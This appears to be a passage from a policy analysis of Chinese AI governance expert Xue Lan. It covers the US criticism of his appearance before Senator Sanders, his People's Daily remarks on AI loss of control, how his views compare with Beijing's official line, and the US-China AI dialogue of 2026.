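*AI and the New McCarthyism*, an essay in the newsletter NonZero, questioned the motives of Nathan Leamer, who had described the guests as members of "CCP-controlled organizations". Leamer runs Build American AI, which is backed by a political fund whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm of Marc Andreessen, another critic of the panel. The essay argued that accusing people of helping China protects the AI industry from both international agreements and domestic regulation. Leamer's industry backing is a fair reason to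 be wary of him, but it isn't evidence about whether Xue is independent.

### Is he an official or a party spokesman?

Of the critics' several charges, the claim that Xue is an official is the easiest to reject. Fox News and Townhall pointed to his chairmanship of the expert committee, which is only an advisory body. They did not cite a more prestigious title, counsellor of the State Council, but that is also an advisory post. HKU's *The Hong Kong Global AI Governance Conference 2026* says that he "currently" serves as a counsellor, which makes it somewhat more likely that he still holds the post, although conference biographies often repeat old information.

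It is harder to judge whether he speaks for the Communist Party. Nothing he said in Washington clearly contradicted Chinese policy. He described China's regulation favourably, and his call to spread access to AI resembled what Premier Li had said at WAIC the previous July. He presented China's controls on online information as protection for children and society. He did not mention political censorship, and Sanders did not press him on it.

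Some of the evidence against Xue is about his employer, Tsinghua University. In the Daily Wire article *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*, Stoll emphasised the university's work with the Chinese government and military. Those links are a good reason for caution about sharing sensitive technology with Tsinghua, but weak evidence that the party tells a professor of public policy what to say about AI risk.

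Xue's agreement with the government does not prove that it instructs him, and none of these critics produced evidence that the party had written or approved his answers. If Xue did back the superintelligence statement, he supported a ban that would also stop Chinese developers. The evidence fits an adviser who speaks within limits set by the party. American listeners can learn from him how China's policy establishment explains its approach, but he is unlikely to volunteer its worst failings.

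### Could he be sincere and still useful to Beijing?

This charge is more serious because it does not depend on Xue taking orders. Michael Rosen called Sanders a "useful idiot" in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026) and suggested that Beijing was using him to hold back American data centres. The essay offered no evidence that Xue took part in such a campaign. Sanders had proposed his moratorium before the panel, and Xue's published answers do not mention data centres or ask the United States to slow down.

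In May, Sam Lyman, a former adviser to Bessent, published an investigation claiming that China-linked actors were amplifying American opposition to data centres. But Domino Theory reported that Samm Sacks, who studies US-China technology relations, thought Chinese state media were probably exploiting existing American arguments. Neither point shows that Xue's appearance changed anyone's mind.

A stronger version of the objection is that cooperation could restrain the United States while China broke its promises. Jack Butler made this case in *Bernie the Dupe*, a column in the Wall Street Journal's Free Expression newsletter. In the fuller text reprinted in Power Line's *From Burlington to Beijing* (2026), he argued that the Soviet Union often violated arms-control agreements and that only credible American force ensured compliance.

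In his answers, Xue proposed shared standards and emergency protocols, but he did not say how either country could check that the other was complying. He knew that verification mattered, since the Venice and Shanghai statements he had signed both raised it.

His rejection of the race narrative could also help China. If Americans rejected it too, they would have less reason to support the restrictions on advanced chips that he had complained about in 2024. So his answers give this objection some support, even if he believes everything he said. But a proposal that serves China's interests can also serve America's, as emergency protocols could during an AI accident.

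### Should foreigners advise on American rules?

Bessent's objection would apply to any foreigner, whatever their ties to a government. It also misdescribes what Xue did. He explained Chinese regulation because Sanders asked about it, and Congress can hear such an explanation without having to copy the rules. His published answers recommend nothing for American domestic law.

Bessent wanted the United States to set global standards, while Xue wanted the two countries to work on safety standards together. Sanders's comparison with the Trump-Xi meeting was a good defence of talking to Chinese experts, but it did not settle who should set the standards. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the American advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, took a view between Bessent's and Xue's. He told Axios that the United States should talk to China about AI "from a position of strength".

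Bessent did not oppose all talks with China. By mid-May he was saying that the US and Chinese governments were discussing guardrails for the most powerful models, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

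## His message to Chinese readers and the return of government talks, May to December 2026

In the months after the Washington panel, Xue wrote and spoke often for Chinese audiences. He repeated his warning about loss of control over AI, which matters because he would be a poor guide to Chinese thinking if he gave it only to foreigners. He gave it in the Communist Party's own newspaper, alongside a lot of praise for the party's leader.

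### The People's Daily interview

The People's Daily published the interview at the end of July 2026, soon after that year's WAIC, and Pekingnology (2026) translated it into English. Xue divided the risks of AI into misuse, loss of control and systemic risk, meaning AI's effects on different parts of society. He called loss of control "the most concerning one" and said that both loss of control and misuse had already begun to emerge.

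Foreign specialists would recognise this list because it resembles the one in the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment led by Yoshua Bengio. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) explains that the report divides frontier risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. Xue narrowed malfunctions to loss of control and ranked it first.

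He returned to the subject when the interviewer, Yang Qiaochu, asked about treating AI as a partner. Xue said that in his own view "humanity must retain ultimate control". He added, unprompted, that more and more people in the industry were asking whether it was time to pause. When Yang asked whether a pause could work, Xue did not answer directly. Instead, he described AI improving itself in a continuous cycle without human engineers, so that nobody could know how capable it might become. "That is a stage that must be avoided," he said, but he did not say who should prevent it or how.

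Xue said more about loss of control to the People's Daily than he had to Sanders, who had asked Zeng Yi about it instead. He did not call for a pause himself, and his remarks do not show whether he had backed the 2025 superintelligence statement.

He also said that society could not let the developers of large models push it forward while it had no say in the direction, and that the wealth from AI should not go only to those developers. He sits on the board of one such developer, SenseTime.

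Much of the rest is what one would expect in a party newspaper. Xue praised President Xi's "vision and foresight" and said the party kept adapting to changing times. When Yang mentioned that Chinese Communists had taken an interest in relativity at their wartime base in Yan'an, Xue agreed and called the party "particularly good at learning". Most of these remarks answered leading questions, and a Chinese academic has little room to disagree in that setting, so they are weak evidence of his private views. The comments on pausing and self-improvement are better evidence, because he steered the conversation there. The editors evidently considered the subject acceptable, since they printed those comments.

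Xue declined to comment at length on the United States but said there was "little reason to expect more from it in this area at present", which made China's leadership more important. Three months earlier he had been urging Americans to cooperate.

He also defended the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China launched in Shanghai in July. Some people suspected it was meant to replace the United Nations in certain areas, which he called "a complete misconception". He said the UN has 193 members and the legitimacy that comes with them, while WAICO would turn agreed ideas into action. Xiao, who works at another Tsinghua centre, reports that some in Washington see WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led grouping on technology supply chains. Xue did not address that suspicion.

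### His other work for Chinese audiences

The interview covers only part of what Xue talks about in China. On 30 July a Tsinghua institute published a speech he had given at a conference that year on how society adopts AI. Most of it, in Pekingnology's translation, is about roads, institutions and habits. He compared AI to the car, which Ford made affordable by cutting the Model T's price from $850 to $300. Cars transformed society only once there were also highways, petrol stations, insurance and driving licences. He said today's large models might be comparable to early engines.

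Xue mentioned human control once in the speech, in a passage on dividing work between people and machines. He cited forecasts of AGI within two or three years mainly as an example of the mistaken belief that technology decides everything. He had made a similar argument in June at the Summer Davos meeting, where he complained that people paid too much attention to the race between frontier models and too little to slow adoption, according to the technology news site 钛媒体.

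In August he discussed extreme AI risk on television. *AI狂飙，如何踩住“刹车”？* (2026), a summary of the programme by its producer, the Shanghai business broadcaster 第一财经, begins with AI that improves itself beyond human understanding. The argument was that people know what nuclear weapons do, whereas much about AI is unknown. Xue suggested technical red lines modelled on the international safety rules of nuclear non-proliferation, and the programme noted that he had signed the 2024 *Science* paper.

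He also cited chipmakers in the 1990s as a precedent for cooperation between rivals, saying that companies including Samsung and Intel did basic research together and then competed on products. The comparison is hopeful, because those companies expected the joint research to improve their products, while a red line would stop a developer from building something it might want to sell.

Xue's longest statement on global governance appeared on 8 October through 闪电新闻, the news app of Shandong's provincial broadcaster. He evidently wrote it before Trump and Xi's late-September summit, because he refers to their meeting as still to come. It is the most political of these texts. He accuses "technologically leading countries", clearly meaning the United States, of deregulating at home and presenting a technology blockade as governance. He also criticises the European Union for postponing its rules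 on high-risk AI to the end of 2027.

Xue then writes that China's proposals won wide support because China offered safety governance just as others were cutting back, and he calls this a strategic choice of timing. China's critics could quote this argument, but he may well believe in the dangers and also see them as a diplomatic opening for China.

The article's practical proposals are better than anything he offered in Washington. Countries test frontier models by different methods and do not recognise one another's results, so their verdicts on the same model are hard to compare. Xue calls this lack of comparable results a matter of survival now that models such as Anthropic's Mythos can find large numbers of security holes by themselves. He wants WAICO to begin with mutual recognition of safety tests, and he proposes that its first working groups cover weapons of mass destruction, attacks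 on critical infrastructure, and loss of control. Mutual recognition would partly fill the gap in his Washington answers about checking compliance, but it would not expose a model that a developer kept hidden.

He also now uses his favourite phrase, "public goods", more broadly. The October article uses it for shared safety tests and, as Premier Li had, for help to developing countries. In November, after an Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen, 21世纪经济报道 titled its interview with him "AI governance is a global public good".

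### Comparison with the official line

The best official text for comparison is Xi's speech at WAIC on 17 July, about two weeks before the interview appeared. According to Xiao, Xi devoted one of the speech's four main parts to safety and said that AI must always be under human control. He also called for measures "to forestall loss of control", in the translation quoted in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that campaigns against developing superintelligence. Domestically, the State Council's "AI Plus" guidelines call for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response, according to *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026).

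Two later statements show the government's position on WAICO and relations with the United States. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told foreign business leaders in October that he welcomed their support for WAICO, which would promote "shared prosperity" and "common security", according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026). Ambassador Xie Feng called AI a possible "new frontier" for cooperation with the United States and proposed that the two countries install "guardrails and brakes" together, according to *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026).

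| Subject | What Xue told Chinese readers | Official line | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | People must keep ultimate control of AI | AI must always be under human control | Repeats it |
| Loss of control | The most worrying of three kinds of risk | China must keep improving measures against it | Stresses it more |
| Self-improving AI | AI must never reach the stage of improving itself without engineers | A general call to prevent loss of control | Goes further, by naming a stage to avoid |
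| Safety cooperation | Mutual recognition of tests, and WAICO working groups on extreme risks | Monitoring, early warning and emergency response | Adds practical detail |
| WAICO | It complements the UN, and more countries should join | It serves shared prosperity and common security | Repeats and defends it |
| The United States | Little to expect from it (July), but useful talks are possible (October) | A partner for guardrails, and a target of complaints about technology restrictions | Gloomier in July, close to it by October |

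Xue's sentence about human control was therefore the safest thing he said, though it sounds bold to many foreign readers. His ranking of the risks and his warning about self-improvement reflected his own views more.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the think tank under the industry ministry that helped found CnAISDA, ranks the risks differently. In November 2025 it published a 58-page report on AI safety. According to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, the academy set priorities by the severity of a harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It rated loss of control and self-aware AI "medium-low priority", considering the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term, and recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

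Xue and the academy disagree about how likely a loss of control is, since Xue said the risk had already begun to emerge. Their positions may differ partly because Xue ranked dangers and the academy ranked tasks. The two statements were made eight months apart, during fast progress in AI, and the academy may have changed its mind since.

The academy's own testing focused on an existing danger. It rated nine of 15 open-source Chinese coding models as medium risk and two as high risk. People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts. The academy also observed that Chinese evaluations mostly check whether models comply with domestic law, policy and values, while foreign ones focus more on frontier risks.

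Some Chinese experts have gone further than Xue, who told the People's Daily that others were discussing a pause. The same newsletter describes an essay by Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who wants the State Council to have legal power to suspend the development or deployment of high-risk AI. Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led a report for China's World Internet Conference that proposed international emergency procedures, including a halt to dangerous experiments.

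### How outsiders read these statements

MIRI's July 2026 memo collects statements by Chinese leaders and experts as evidence that China wants to coordinate on AI. It quotes Xue only once, on the fragmented agreements he had complained about to Sanders, and that quotation is not evidence of what China would agree to. The memo also names Xue among three CnAISDA leaders who have voiced concern about the "deadly potential of superhuman AI", but the quotation that follows is from Andrew Yao.

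MIRI could have made a stronger case from the *Science* paper, or from the People's Daily interview if it had appeared in time. The memo's better evidence comes from people who can speak for the state, especially Xi. The memo also wrongly dates CnAISDA's founding to June 2025 instead of February.

Chinese readers also get Western arguments about extreme risk from sources other than Xue. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026) draws on a research fellow's collection of more than 60 mainland Chinese items about four American texts on advanced AI, including the scenario "AI 2027" and an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Of the 61 main sources, 85 percent took no position on the arguments, and the fellow judged most of the coverage serious and sympathetic. "AI 2027" and Amodei's essay probably each had more than a million readers in total.

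Only 43 percent of the writers mentioned US-China competition, a central theme of all four texts. One financial news provider translated almost all of Amodei's essay but dropped the paragraph that singled out the Communist Party as a threat. The fellow thought that contributors and editors had probably made these omissions without state instructions.

The Sanders panel received similar coverage. Several Chinese sites carried a prominent commentary that stressed the senator's fears of extinction and his idea of a treaty like those of the Cold War. According to AI Frontiers, the commentary focused more on Sanders than on his Chinese guests.

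The study measured what people published and roughly how many read it, so it cannot show that anyone changed their mind. It also sampled only outlets that had chosen to cover these texts. Oliver Guest, who co-wrote the Carnegie paper on CnAISDA, supervised the study, so it comes from the same small circle of analysts. The study found that only one state media outlet and one state-backed think tank took an interest in the four texts. Someone like Xue can publish a similar concern in the People's Daily, where Amodei is unlikely to be published.

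Xue is also less typical of the Chinese side than his prominence suggests. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* draws on several Track 2 meetings its writer attended, where Chinese policymakers and industry people were mostly concerned with chip restrictions, content rules and copyright, while the Americans wanted to talk about catastrophe and loss of control. An American who assumed Xue's ranking of risks was the usual Chinese one would misjudge most of the Chinese participants.

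### The official channel

The two governments first held talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese criticised American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs. Some on the American side later complained that China had sent mainly diplomats and general policy officials, who did not seriously discuss frontier risks. That November, Xi and President Biden agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Formal talks on AI risk then stopped for about two years.

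Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had attacked the Sanders panel weeks before, called this one of the visit's three most important achievements. He expected talks within four to eight weeks, aimed at keeping powerful models away from non-state groups. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) collected Chinese experts' views from around the time of the visit. It cited Xiao and other scholars from Tsinghua and Fudan, but not Xue.

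The talks took about four months to arrange and took place in New York on 20 September, during a round of trade negotiations. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation, and Bessent led the American one with Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The report has one sentence on the AI discussion. China's commerce ministry later called the discussion the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

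Later that week Trump received Xi at the White House. The two governments announced that they had established an AI dialogue and would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match closely except that the Americans write "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese write "AI". Before the next exchange, due in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

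The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked for closer coordination on AI's security risks and repeated that AI must stay under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump said the same day that he opposed global regulation of AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported. Bessent then announced that the leaders had agreed on one point, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

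There is no public evidence that Xue attended any of these talks or helped prepare them. The reports from New York name only the senior negotiators, so he or other experts could have advised in private. Xiao argued in September that companies and universities have most of the knowledge about frontier risk while governments have the authority, and that the two countries need better channels between them. Xue would be an obvious candidate to serve as such a channel, but nobody has reported that the government gave him that role.

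In his October article Xue expected the first talks to give priority to a mutual notification system for risks from frontier models, and the leaders did agree on an incident channel. This does not establish a link between his article and the agreement, because others had already raised the idea. Xiao had proposed something similar in May and again on 3 September, Cai Cuihong of Fudan had listed incident reporting among possible subjects in May, and American experts had been making the same case in Track 2 meetings. Xue may simply have been well informed about an idea that many people on both sides already shared.
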